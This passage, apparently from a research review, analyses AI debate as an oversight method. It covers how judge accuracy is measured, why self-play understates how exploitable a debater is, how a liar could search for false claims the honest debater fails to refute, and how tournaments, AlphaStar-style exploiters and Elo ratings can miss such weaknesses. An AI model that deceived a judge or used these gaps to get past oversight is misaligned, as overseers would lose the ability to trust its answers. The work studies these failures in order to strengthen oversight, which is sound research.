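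The critic in this experiment could agree with the solution, and the solver defended an answer it had chosen, so neither had to argue for a claim it considered false. Elasky and colleagues therefore show when a second opinion helps a weak judge, but not how well the judge would cope with a debater trying to mislead it.

If judges mostly respond to the evidence each side presents first, their accuracy can rise without the debaters getting better at exposing lies or harder to exploit.

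### How separate ratings predict accuracy

The separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer explain why accuracy rises in some experiments and not others. When a model debates its own copy, one copy plays at the model's correct-side rating and the other at its incorrect-side rating. Call the difference between them the model's truth advantage. The Elo formula then gives

**accuracy between copies = 1 / (1 + 10^(−truth advantage / 400))**

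With no advantage, the judge is right half the time. An advantage of 200 points predicts about 76% accuracy.

Among Khan and colleagues' debaters, the truth advantage grew with overall rating, which is why the judge's accuracy rose. Among Kenton and colleagues' debaters, it grew only slightly on the reading tasks and showed no clear trend on tasks where the judge had all the information.

Nothing in the rating system forces the advantage to grow. A debater's overall rating goes up if it gets better at defending either answer, while accuracy depends on the difference between the two skills. Consider two imaginary debaters:

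| Debater | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Accuracy between copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 100 | −100 | 76% |
| Y | 200 | 100 | 64% |

Y beats X 85% of the time when Y has the correct answer and 50% of the time when it has the wrong one, for an overall win rate of 67%. Y is more persuasive, yet the judge is less accurate when Y debates itself, because Y is much better than X at arguing for wrong answers and only somewhat better at arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues could have found this pattern, so the rise in judge accuracy with stronger debaters is a real discovery about their models.

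The same example shows that the trend has limits. When X argues for the truth against Y, both sides have a rating of 100, so the judge is right only half the time. The judge's 76% accuracy in debates between copies of X depended on the liar being no better than X.

### Accuracy against the best possible liar

Let c(A, B) be the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer when A argues for it and B argues against it. The experiments report

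**self-play accuracy of A = c(A, A)**

To know whether an opponent could exploit the honest side, we need

**worst-case accuracy of A = lowest c(A, B) for any policy B**

Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than self-play accuracy, because a copy of A is one of the possible liars. It could be much lower, and we can't work out how much lower from self-play accuracy. Researchers still define judge accuracy by self-play, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* did in 2025.

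Self-play accuracy also has no direct bearing on exploitability as a whole. An attacker argues for the correct answer in half its debates, winning a share c(B, A), and for the wrong answer in the other half, winning a share 1 − c(A, B). It can use a different strategy for each. Averaging the two and subtracting one half gives

**exploitability of A = ½ × (highest c(B, A) − lowest c(A, B))**

In the example, if no attacker does better than Y, X has an exploitability of ½ × (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.175. The formula doesn't include the self-play figure c(A, A), so a model that gives 90% accuracy against its own copy can be more exploitable than one that gives 60%.

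Debating a copy of itself is a particularly weak test of whether a debater can be exploited, because the copy has the same skills and blind spots. Suppose a debater tends to ignore the last few pages of a story. When it argues for the truth, it misses any refutation in those pages. But the copy arguing for the lie has no reason to favour claims that only those pages refute, because it hasn't noticed that its opponent is likely to miss the refutation. Debates between copies may therefore rarely reveal the weakness, whereas an attacker that learned about it could use it in every debate.

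Radhakrishnan came closest to testing unequal debaters, comparing judge accuracy across pairs in which the honest and dishonest sides had different Elo ratings. He reported that these differences affected accuracy "quite seriously". They affected the most heavily trained judge notably less, but it was still far from immune. The stronger dishonest debaters were only other checkpoints and best-of-N versions of the same model, and none had trained against a particular honest debater. A dedicated attacker could copy the best of them, so it would do at least as well. Radhakrishnan proposed testing debate against models that deliberately try to defeat the oversight.

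### Honest debaters that miss the best reply

There is also direct evidence that honest debaters leave openings. Human judges gave 161 wrong answers in the 953 judgements of Khan and colleagues' main test, and the researchers read the transcript and the judge's explanation for each one. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Some mistakes had several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

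In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its evidence poorly. The story often contained a passage that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest debater didn't quote it. In 26%, the honest debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent's arguments. Mistakes by the judge were less common, with inattention contributing to 25% and faulty logic to 2%. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to support with quotations.

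Khan and colleagues conclude that their debaters limited accuracy more than their judges did. An honest debater that could read a passage refuting the lie, but didn't use it, has the kind of weakness an attacker looks for. The liar in these debates was a copy of the same model and had no special knowledge of what its opponent would miss, so it won when it happened to make an argument that the honest debater answered poorly.

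A rough calculation shows how much a deliberate search could add. Suppose a liar can choose among ten plausible false claims on each question, and the honest debater fails to refute any given claim 12% of the time. A liar that picks a claim at random wins 12% of debates. If the failures are independent, a liar that knows which claims its opponent will fail to refute wins whenever there is at least one, which is 1 − 0.88^10, or 72% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because real failures aren't independent (some questions are easy for the honest debater whichever claim the liar makes) and no attacker would have perfect knowledge. Still, a judge could be 88% accurate when copies debate each other and far less accurate when the liar searches for claims its opponent will miss.

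The weak point differs by task. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, 12 on formal logic and 12 on common misconceptions. Poor play by the honest debater explained only three. In 11 of the 12 logic debates the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. A better honest debater might not have changed those verdicts. In logic debates, an attacker would look for arguments the judge can't follow rather than passages the honest debater overlooks.

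### Other explanations for the rising trend

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the underlying language model best predicted persuasiveness, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive. A more capable model is likely to understand the story better, find better quotations and make fewer mistakes. These abilities could make it both more persuasive and more helpful to the judge, so persuasiveness itself may not be why the judge does better. Stronger debaters did use more genuine quotations, which the judge could trust.

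Comparing versions of one model removes this confound, but the evidence is more mixed. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy rose with persuasiveness as they increased the number of drafts for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Arnesen, Rein and Michael consider the direction of the trend ambiguous for the strongest debaters in that experiment, those at GPT-4's level. The trend was also weaker when the drafts were selected by a different model from the judge. The best single-model evidence is Arnesen, Rein and Michael's own 4-point gain, and their comparison with consultancy suggests that the gain came more from better evidence than from better rebuttal.

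The main models in these experiments may also be poor liars, because developers had trained them all to be helpful and truthful. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest side advice on how to deceive, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They dropped the separate prompts and chose questions with tempting wrong answers, which made concessions rarer.

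Concessions can't easily explain why accuracy rises with persuasiveness, because they lower a debater's rating and so would tend to produce the opposite trend. But reluctance to lie can inflate self-play accuracy even when the debater never openly concedes, and an attacker trained only to win wouldn't have that reluctance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* raises the same concern. It found that models win more often when arguing for their own views, so part of the apparent advantage of truth may come from how today's models behave when arguing against what they believe.

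The trend also covers a limited range of skill. GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from choosing among 32 drafts instead of 16, so the experiment could not show what happens with much more persuasive debaters. Accuracy might keep rising, or it might rise only until liars learn to make arguments too tangled for anyone to refute, a possibility that Arnesen, Rein and Michael acknowledge. Liars do seem to have room to improve. When the scoring model rated 16 drafts of an argument, its ratings varied more for the wrong answer than for the right one, so picking the best draft can raise a dishonest argument's score more. This seems to have mattered in consultancy, where best-of-N helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones.

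Newer experiments with stronger models don't settle the question, because Carro and colleagues varied the judge but not the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues changed both together.

### What the trend does rule out

The simplest way for debate to fail is for persuasive technique to sway the judge more than truth does. As debaters got better at winning, they would rely more on confident prose, repetition and other techniques that work equally well for either answer. The correct-side and incorrect-side ratings would then rise by the same amount and accuracy would stay flat, or the incorrect-side rating would rise more and accuracy would fall.

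When Khan and colleagues selected arguments on reading questions purely for their appeal to a judge, without using the correct answers, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew. Human judges were also less accurate in debates between copies of two weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's experiment, debate training led the model to quote more from the story, while consultancy training, without an opponent, led it to quote less and repeat itself more. Having an opponent seems to have discouraged the model from relying on repetition instead of quotations to persuade the judge.

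Self-play accuracy is also the right measure for some purposes. In the original proposal, the two debaters are copies of one model, so if training has finished and no outsider can take part, self-play accuracy is the accuracy that users get. Worst-case accuracy matters when training continues. Each round moves the dishonest side towards a best response by rewarding it for finding claims that the current honest side can't refute. The honest side may learn to answer those claims just as quickly, but accuracy in earlier self-play debates doesn't show whether it will.

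## Why can a tournament miss the opponent that matters?

A tournament only shows how a debater does against the opponents that researchers entered. If the pool leaves out the policy that would beat the debater most often, neither the win rates nor the ratings fitted to them will show the debater's weakness to that policy. This is a realistic worry because debate experiments use narrow pools. Researchers can widen a pool, but two of the best-developed ways to do so involve training attackers.

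### What the results prove about the worst case

Call w(B, A) − 1/2 the loss of debater A to opponent B. It is positive if B wins more than half their debates. For any pool of opponents,

**average loss to the pool ≤ largest loss to a pool member ≤ exploitability of A**

The first inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The second holds because exploitability is the largest loss to any policy, including those in the pool, so it can't be smaller than the largest loss to a pool member.

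For example, if five opponents win 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60% of their debates against A, they win 42% on average, so A's average loss is −0.08. The largest loss is 0.10, so A's exploitability is at least 0.10. It could be as high as 0.5, because the five results don't rule out a sixth opponent that wins every debate.

A tournament therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, though that bound can be informative for weak debaters. In the most one-sided match that Khan and colleagues report, plain GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 86.5% of verdicts, so its exploitability with that judge was at least about 0.36. For a debater that beats everyone in the pool, the largest loss is negative, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that exploitability can't be below zero. We therefore learn least about the debaters at the top of the table, which a developer would most want to use.

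The lower bound applies to true win rates, not measured ones. Suppose a debater plays 19 opponents that each have a true win rate of 50% against it, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The luckiest opponent will appear to win about 54% of the time. Rerunning that match on new questions removes the bias.

Adding a stronger opponent doesn't necessarily help either. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to play Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, and matched it against a near-perfect player. The program lost an average of 0.72 per game. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, so the near-perfect player won only 30% of what it could have. Near-perfect play protects a player from losing but isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks at random can't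 be beaten in the long run, but only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. Similarly, a pool could include an excellent debater and still miss most of another debater's exploitability.

### Choosing at random among pool members

A natural idea is to combine the pool members into a less predictable opponent by drawing one at random before each debate. If the draw picks opponent B₁ with probability p₁, B₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the mixture's win rate against A is

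**p₁ × w(B₁, A) + p₂ × w(B₂, A) + … + pₙ × w(Bₙ, A)**

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest win rate in it. In the example above, an even mixture of the two best opponents wins 52.5%, while the best one alone wins 60%. However many mixtures we try, the lower bound stays at 0.10. (Mixing can make the mixture itself harder to exploit, but that is a benefit to the defender.)

The calculation assumes that the member is drawn before the question is known and plays the whole debate. Relaxing either condition creates a new policy, which may do better than every existing member. For example, two opponents might each win 45% overall, one by winning 60% on questions about characters' motives and 30% on questions about events, and the other by doing the reverse. An opponent that reads the question first and then uses the stronger of the two would win 60% on both kinds. Researchers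 could build this opponent from existing results by using half of the questions to learn which member does best on each kind and testing the rule on the other half. It would give a better lower bound for very little money, but it could use only arguments that some pool member already makes.

### Why debate pools are narrow

Khan and colleagues' debaters came from only four language models, and the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* came from one training run. Elasky and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic in each pairing, so every solver faced only one opponent.

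The debaters in these pools also didn't learn to beat any particular opponent. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, points out that earlier studies using best-of-N either gave the opponent a placeholder speech or asked a model to pick the most persuasive draft. Both methods favour arguments that tend to persuade the judge whoever the opponent is. They don't favour arguments that exploit one opponent's weakness, because the opponent's reply plays no part in the selection.

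Self-play uses the opponent's real replies, but the opponent is a copy of the debater with the same blind spots, which training may not remove. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only arguments the model produces, so if neither copy ever refutes a certain false claim, training never rewards the refutation.

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same model acts as solver and critic, so the critic has to notice errors that it overlooked while solving the problem. It has some chance of doing so, because it gets different instructions and reads a finished solution. But even when the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change.

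Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) directly measured how much players adapt to the partners they train with, though in games simpler than debate. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained pairs of players several times with the same method, changing only the random seed. They then compared the rewards of players who had trained together with those of players from different runs. In laser tag, where players move around a small map and score by hitting each other with a beam, changing partners reduced the total reward by 34%, 63% or 72%, depending on the map. The losses were larger on maps where players saw less of what was happening. In two other games, about collecting apples and reaching a destination, the loss was 2% or less.

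Laser tag isn't zero-sum, so these losses are not exploitability. They show that identical training can produce players whose skills depend heavily on who they practised with, and also that this doesn't happen in every game. Nobody knows which case debate resembles. A similar test would be easy to run by comparing how often proposers win against critics from their own run and from other runs. (The total reward would be useless here, since in debate it always adds up to one.)

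A narrow pool would matter less if training reliably brought debaters close to an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover–estimator debate, a protocol designed so that its equilibria lead to correct answers. But the models settled on degenerate strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information. One set of experiments doesn't show that this always happens.

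### Winning lines that rarely appear

Pool members may be capable of a damaging argument and still almost never make it. Take a model that produces a winning line once in 10,000 samples. With best-of-16, the chance that at least one draft contains the line is

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^16 ≈ 0.16%**

A match in Khan and colleagues' tournament had 582 debates, and each debater made three arguments per debate, or 1,746 in all. A best-of-16 debater would therefore find the winning argument about three times. Even if the scoring model picked it every time and it turned three losses into wins, the debater's win rate would rise by half a percentage point. The standard error was about 2 points, so the increase would be too small to detect, even though the argument appeared in the transcripts.

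Best-of-N can multiply the probability of a rare line of argument by at most N. Training can exceed that limit because each update builds on the last. If the line wins and training keeps doubling its odds, 14 doublings take it from one sample in 10,000 to 62% of samples. Best-of-16 is equivalent to at most four doublings. The model must produce the line a few times before training can reinforce it, but at 1,000 debates per training step, the line would appear about once every ten steps.

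Training can also build a winning argument piece by piece. Suppose the argument requires four choices, each of which the model makes one time in ten, so that it makes all four in only one of every 10,000 samples. If each choice is slightly useful by itself, training can reinforce them separately, because each appears in a tenth of the samples. Once the model makes each choice 90% of the time, it produces the complete argument in 66% of debates.

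Training finds more strategies than sampling does, but it can miss those whose parts are harmful until they are all in place. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described this problem in a strategy video game in their 2019 paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A player that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to get through the thousands of moves needed to discover that aircraft can work, so the researchers used records of human games to keep such strategies in play. Timbers and colleagues had a related problem in chess. Their attacker failed against the later checkpoints of one program, and they think it never found a first win to learn from.

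Arcadia Alignment tried a more thorough search without any training. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a judge score the exchanges. The critic could then pick the critique that did the most damage to a particular solution, rather than the one that sounded best in general. For each question, generating the arguments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

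Selecting better critiques did not significantly change the average accuracy of the solutions the proposer chose. This is some evidence that the critic's first attempt already captured most of what ordinary sampling could find. It is much weaker evidence about rare arguments, because a sample of 50 critiques has only a 0.5% chance of including a particular argument that appears once in 10,000 critiques. The group also notes that its search starts again on every question, whereas a critic trained with reinforcement learning could learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others.

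### Exploits that work on a few kinds of question

An exploit may also work only on a narrow range of questions. If an opponent wins every debate on 2% of the questions and half the debates on the rest, its overall win rate is 51%. Khan and colleagues used 291 questions, so the exploit would affect about six of them, which is too few to distinguish this opponent from an ordinary one.

Such an exploit is also harder to learn by chance. If it works on only one question in 50, and the winning line appears once in 10,000 samples on those questions, a model training on all questions will use it successfully about once in 500,000 samples. An attacker training only on the questions where it works will do so about once in 10,000. None of the debate tournaments included a debater trained in this way.

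Averaged over all the questions, the debater's exploitability from this source is only 0.01. But if an opponent can influence which questions come up, or if the affected questions are the important ones, the relevant figure is the 0.5 it loses on those questions. Arcadia Alignment saw a milder version of this pattern, in which optimising the critic had a significant effect on some individual questions that disappeared in the average. A report of exploitability should therefore state which questions it covers and whether the attacker may choose among them.

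### Widening the pool with independent training runs

These are problems with narrow pools, and researchers can address them by building wider ones. The simplest method is to train several debaters separately, with different random seeds or, better, different underlying models, and enter them all in the tournament. In laser tag, changing only the seed produced very different partners. Debaters from separate runs may likewise learn to check different things, so that one makes claims the other has never had to answer.

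Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. The number of matches can stay small, though, because measuring one debater requires only its own results. In a pool of 50 debaters, a lower bound on one debater's exploitability takes 49 matches, compared with 1,225 for a full ranking.

The weakness of this method is that nobody trains the new debaters to beat the debater being tested. Each run trains a debater against a copy of itself, with the same judge and often the same pretraining as the other runs. The runs may produce a damaging opponent, but only by chance.

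### The exploiters in AlphaStar's league

The StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues built at DeepMind, AlphaStar, trained in a league where some players existed only to find weaknesses in others. StarCraft II players build armies and fight in real time, and many strategies beat one another in circles. The league had three kinds of player:

- **Main agents** were the players that the researchers wanted to keep. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on frozen copies of earlier league members, meeting those they often lost to more frequently. In the simplest version of this rule, an opponent that a main agent beats 40% of the time comes up twelve times as often as one it beats 95% of the time.
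- **Main exploiters** trained against the current main agents. If they were winning less than 20% of games, they spent half their time on older and usually easier versions. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, which encouraged it to find something different next time.
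- **League exploiters** trained against every past player and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of a reset after each saved copy.

An exploiter could be a weak player overall, relying on one specialised strategy that would fail against most other opponents. The main agents then had to learn to deal with that strategy. Vinyals and colleagues emphasised difficult opponents because they worried that maximising the average win rate would produce players that are easy to exploit. If opponents were drawn evenly from a league of hundreds, a main agent could largely ignore the one player that could beat it.

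A smaller experiment on one map tested what the exploiters contributed. The researchers assess exploitability with the second measure below, which compares whole leagues, each playing its best mixture of members.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

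The exploiters improved both figures, but the league comparison shows more clearly how weak the first league was. The ratings came from a test pool that included exploiters, so a pool without them might have shown a smaller difference.

The full league also shows how orderly a narrow pool can look. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with a win rate of at least 70%. About 3,000,000 of these trios included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but that can't account for a difference of this size. If a quarter of the players had been main agents and such trios had been equally common among all types of player, nearly 50,000 would have consisted entirely of main agents. Someone who saw only the main agents' results would have found that newer versions consistently beat older ones,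 and might have concluded that one rating per player was enough.

The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, or about 46 chip-years in total, and produced almost 900 players. Even a pool that large gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, and the training didn't remove every weakness. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server, but it played anonymously, and the researchers say these games didn't directly measure how exploitable it was by opponents who could play it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before (Garisto, 2019).

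### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to grow a pool, which they call policy-space response oracles. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a good response to a given opponent. For debate it would work like this:

1. Start with a few debaters and measure the win rate between every pair.
2. Use the table of win rates to choose a mixture of debaters, such as one that no pool member can beat more than half the time.
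3. Train a new debater against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new debater to the pool, play its matches and return to step 2.

The method extends an older algorithm, double oracle, which computes exact best responses instead of training approximate ones. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium. When the best response can't win more than half its games against the current mixture, the mixture's exploitability is zero by definition. In the worst case, the algorithm has to add every strategy in the game before it reaches an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has only three strategies, but the number of possible debate policies is enormous.

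Trained responses weaken the guarantee because, if step 3 fails to produce a winning debater, there may be nothing left to exploit or training may have failed to find a remaining weakness. The guarantee also covers only the mixture as a whole, so any single debater in it may still be easy to beat.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, with each level responding to those below. On the laser tag map where changing partners had reduced the reward by 72%, three levels cut the loss to 25%, five to 16% and ten to 15%, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels. In Leduc poker, both versions of their method did better against a fixed set of opponents than a method based on self-play, but the self-play method produced less exploitable players. A researcher who looked only at results against the fixed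 opponents would have preferred the more exploitable players.

The main difficulty is training. Each response requires a new reinforcement learning run, which may take a long time, and the debater may have to relearn basic skills if training starts from scratch. The table of results also keeps growing. At 582 debates per match, a complete table for 50 debaters would take about 713,000 debates. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce this work. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the procedure, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies.

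One variant saves many matches by responding only to the newest member of the pool. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Their system writes game-playing programs and tests them against a fixed opponent until progress stops, then makes the current champion the next opponent. They wanted to avoid programs that only exploit the flaws of one static opponent. However, a player that faces only the latest champion may lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

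Exploiters and response oracles widen a pool effectively because they add attackers. AlphaStar's main exploiters attacked the main agents, and each new response in Lanctot and colleagues' method attacks the current mixture. A debater that trains against a mixture divides its effort among all the members, so it may miss a weakness that only one of them has. To find out how exploitable one debater is, researchers can make it the only member of the mixture, so that step 3 trains an attacker against it alone.

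## What does a single rating leave out?

A rating summarises a debater's results against the whole pool, so very bad results against one opponent can have little effect on it if the debater does well against most others. This problem is easier to fix than the absence of such an opponent from the tournament, because the bad results are already in the table of win rates.

### Cycles, copies and dilution

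Suppose A wins 90% of its debates against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 90% against A. Each debater wins half its debates overall, so all three get the same rating and the Elo formula predicts 50% for every match. Three evenly matched debaters would also get the same ratings, but here each debater loses 90% of its debates to one rival, so its exploitability is at least 0.4. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where Elo can't predict the winner of any pairing.

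If eight more copies of B join the tournament, A's average win rate rises from 50% to 82%, because it now beats nine of its ten opponents 90% of the time. A is no better than before and still wins only 10% of its debates against C. But Elo ratings fitted by maximum likelihood, the method Kenton and colleagues used, put A about 248 points above B and 495 above C, which implies that A should beat C in about 95% of debates.

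Debate pools contain near-copies. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, 14 of the 20 debaters were versions of two language models. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can inflate ratings, which is a particular problem when developers use ratings to decide which models to keep training.

A large pool can also dilute a bad result. A debater that wins 80% against 19 opponents and 0% against one more has an average of 76%. If the opponents are equally rated, the drop from 80% to 76% lowers its rating by about 41 points. A debater that won 76% against all twenty would have about the same rating but no losing matchup. With 99 ordinary opponents instead of 19, the one 0% matchup would lower the rating by less than 9 points.

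The attacker's own rating may not reveal the weakness either. Suppose the attacker always beats the debater but wins only 20% of its debates against the 19 ordinary opponents, who are evenly matched with one another. The fit then places the attacker about 386 points below the debater and predicts that the attacker will lose 90% of their debates.

### The part of a win-rate table that ratings capture

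Balduzzi and colleagues show exactly what goes missing. They convert every win rate into log-odds, the scale on which Elo ratings add up. In Elo's units, a win rate of w is worth 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points, so 90% is worth 382 points. Each entry in the table then splits into two parts:

**log-odds of A against B = (rating of A − rating of B) + cyclic part of A against B**

In this split, a debater's rating is its average log-odds against the pool, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't account for. Each debater's cyclic part adds up to zero across all opponents, so it doesn't show up in the average.

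A single set of Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if, for every three debaters A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. In a cycle where each of these win rates is 90%, they add up to 1,145 Elo points.

Results can have a cyclic part even when no debaters beat each other in a circle. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the best-of-4, best-of-2 and plain versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo rank in a consistent order, but no set of ratings matches their three results exactly. The rating differences around the loop add up to 55 + 58 − 86, or about 28 points, instead of the zero that an exact match would give. Split evenly, that is a cyclic part of about 9 points per match, which changes each predicted win rate by little more than one percentage point. Sampling error could easily produce a total this large, so a small cyclic part in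 measured win rates is not evidence of one in the true win rates.

Larger cycles occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at Zen, a Go program, and several versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version of AlphaGo relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

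They fixed the predictions by giving each program two more numbers, x and y, and adding x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ to the rating difference between programs 1 and 2. If x and y are plotted as a position on a map, three programs spaced evenly around the centre can each have an advantage over the next, in a cycle. With these extra numbers, the model predicted the right winner in all three pairings.

### Wrong rankings without a cycle

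Elo ratings can put debaters in the wrong order even when there is no cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. A set of results is transitive if, whenever P beats Q and Q beats R, P also beats R. Elo makes the stronger assumption that the log-odds of P beating R equal the log-odds of P beating Q plus the log-odds of Q beating R.

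For example, suppose P beats both Q and R in 55% of debates, while Q beats R in 95%. P is the only debater that wins more than half its debates against every opponent. But its average win rate is 55%, whereas Q's is 70% because Q beats R, the weakest debater, so often. The fit puts Q about 77 points above P and predicts that Q will win 61% of their debates, when it actually wins 45%. Anyone who picked the top-rated debater would therefore choose Q over P, despite Q's known losing record against P.

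Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength and a consistency. The stronger player is the favourite, and its log-odds of winning are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. P can then be the strongest of the three but win only narrowly, because its consistency is low. When they withheld a fifth of the results from a range of games, this model generally predicted them better than Elo did, especially in highly cyclic games.

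### Three remedies and what they recover

All three remedies below use only opponents that are already in the pool.

Researchers can publish the full table of win rates, which shows the losing match in every example above and reveals the copies by their nearly identical rows. An appendix to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gives the win rates for each pair of models. The final win rates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* are instead calculated from the Elo ratings, against an average debater, so one bad match would barely affect them. A full table requires every pair to play, but in Khan and colleagues' tournament 150 of the 190 pairs never did.

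A shorter alternative is to report each debater's score in its worst match. Adding weak opponents, or copies of opponents the debater already beats, can't raise this score. Once a rerun on new questions confirms the score, it also gives a lower bound on exploitability.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, changes how much each opponent counts:

1. Find a mixture of pool members that no other member or mixture can beat on average, measured in log-odds.
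2. If several mixtures qualify, choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each debater by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the cycle of three, each debater gets a weight of one third and a score of zero. After the eight copies enter, the nine versions of B share a weight of one third, and every score is still zero. The method has removed A's undeserved lead. But the scores show only that no debater is better than any other, and they would also all be zero if each of the three won half its debates against each opponent.

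| Example | Ratings | Worst match | Nash averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle of three | All equal | 10% for each debater | All tie |
| A, C and nine copies of B | A leads B by 248 points and C by 495 | 10% for A | All tie |
| 80% against 19 opponents, 0% against a specialist | The debater leads the 19 by 193 points | 0% for the debater | All tie |

In the last row, the specialist, the debater and the 19 ordinary opponents also form a cycle, so Nash averaging cancels the debater's lead but doesn't show that the debater always loses to the specialist. (The calculation needs a small positive number in place of a win rate of zero, which has infinite log-odds.) If the specialist beat everyone, Nash averaging would give it all the weight, and each debater's score would depend only on its result against the specialist.

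Nash averaging therefore works well for correcting a ranking for copies but poorly for finding a weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the quality of its results is limited by the pool of players, and that a small change in the results of matches can change the weights sharply. In one of their examples, the best mixture gives half its weight to each of two players when the first loses narrowly to the second, but all its weight to the first when the first wins narrowly. With 50 or 100 debates per match, chance alone could decide which mixture researchers report.

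A debater's result in its worst match is the most useful single measure of exploitability, but it shouldn't replace the rating. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, although the first is the better player. Both programs lose their worst match, but a rating tells them apart.

### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

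Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give the best general defence of ratings in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They argue that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Games such as Hex and tic-tac-toe have many cycles among middling strategies, but far fewer among the very weak and the very strong. This makes sense, because middling players can have many different mixes of strengths and weaknesses, while a nearly perfect player has few weaknesses left for a rival to target. If debate has this shape, a single rating should work better as debaters improve.

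Studies of other games give this some support. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess after grouping players by Elo rating, although grouping averages away individual players' results. Bertrand and colleagues found that chess is more transitive than StarCraft. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program whose training league included exploiters, fits the pattern less well. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of cyclic relations in that league was strongly correlated with players' strength, unlike in Hex.

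Even in a game shaped exactly like a spinning top, a strong player could still have opponents that reliably beat it. One way to measure the spinning top's width is to find the best mixture of players, remove everyone in it as the top layer, and repeat with those who remain. The mixture from the top layer at least breaks even on average against every player below, but an individual member may not. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat rock but lost to paper and scissors, that move would be in the second layer and would still beat rock every time. A developer who deploys only one debater takes the same risk, because that debater could be in the top layer and still lose consistently to one from a lower layer.

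Debate also shares features with games that don't fit the pattern, such as Blotto. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division. A debater with 150 words must likewise decide which claims to defend and which to leave alone, and a liar who knew the decision in advance could put its false claim where the debater wouldn't check.

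Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that games in which players can exchange a lot of information before the result is settled contain very long cycles. Each player can use its early moves as a code that identifies its strategy, and the two can then play to whatever result the cycle requires. Since n bits give 2ⁿ codes, ten bits allow a cycle of 1,024 strategies. A debate speech carries far more than ten bits, and a debater can lose on purpose by conceding, so debate almost certainly contains such cycles. But the cycles depend on players losing on purpose, which debaters trained to win have no reason to do.

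### Cycles in actual debates

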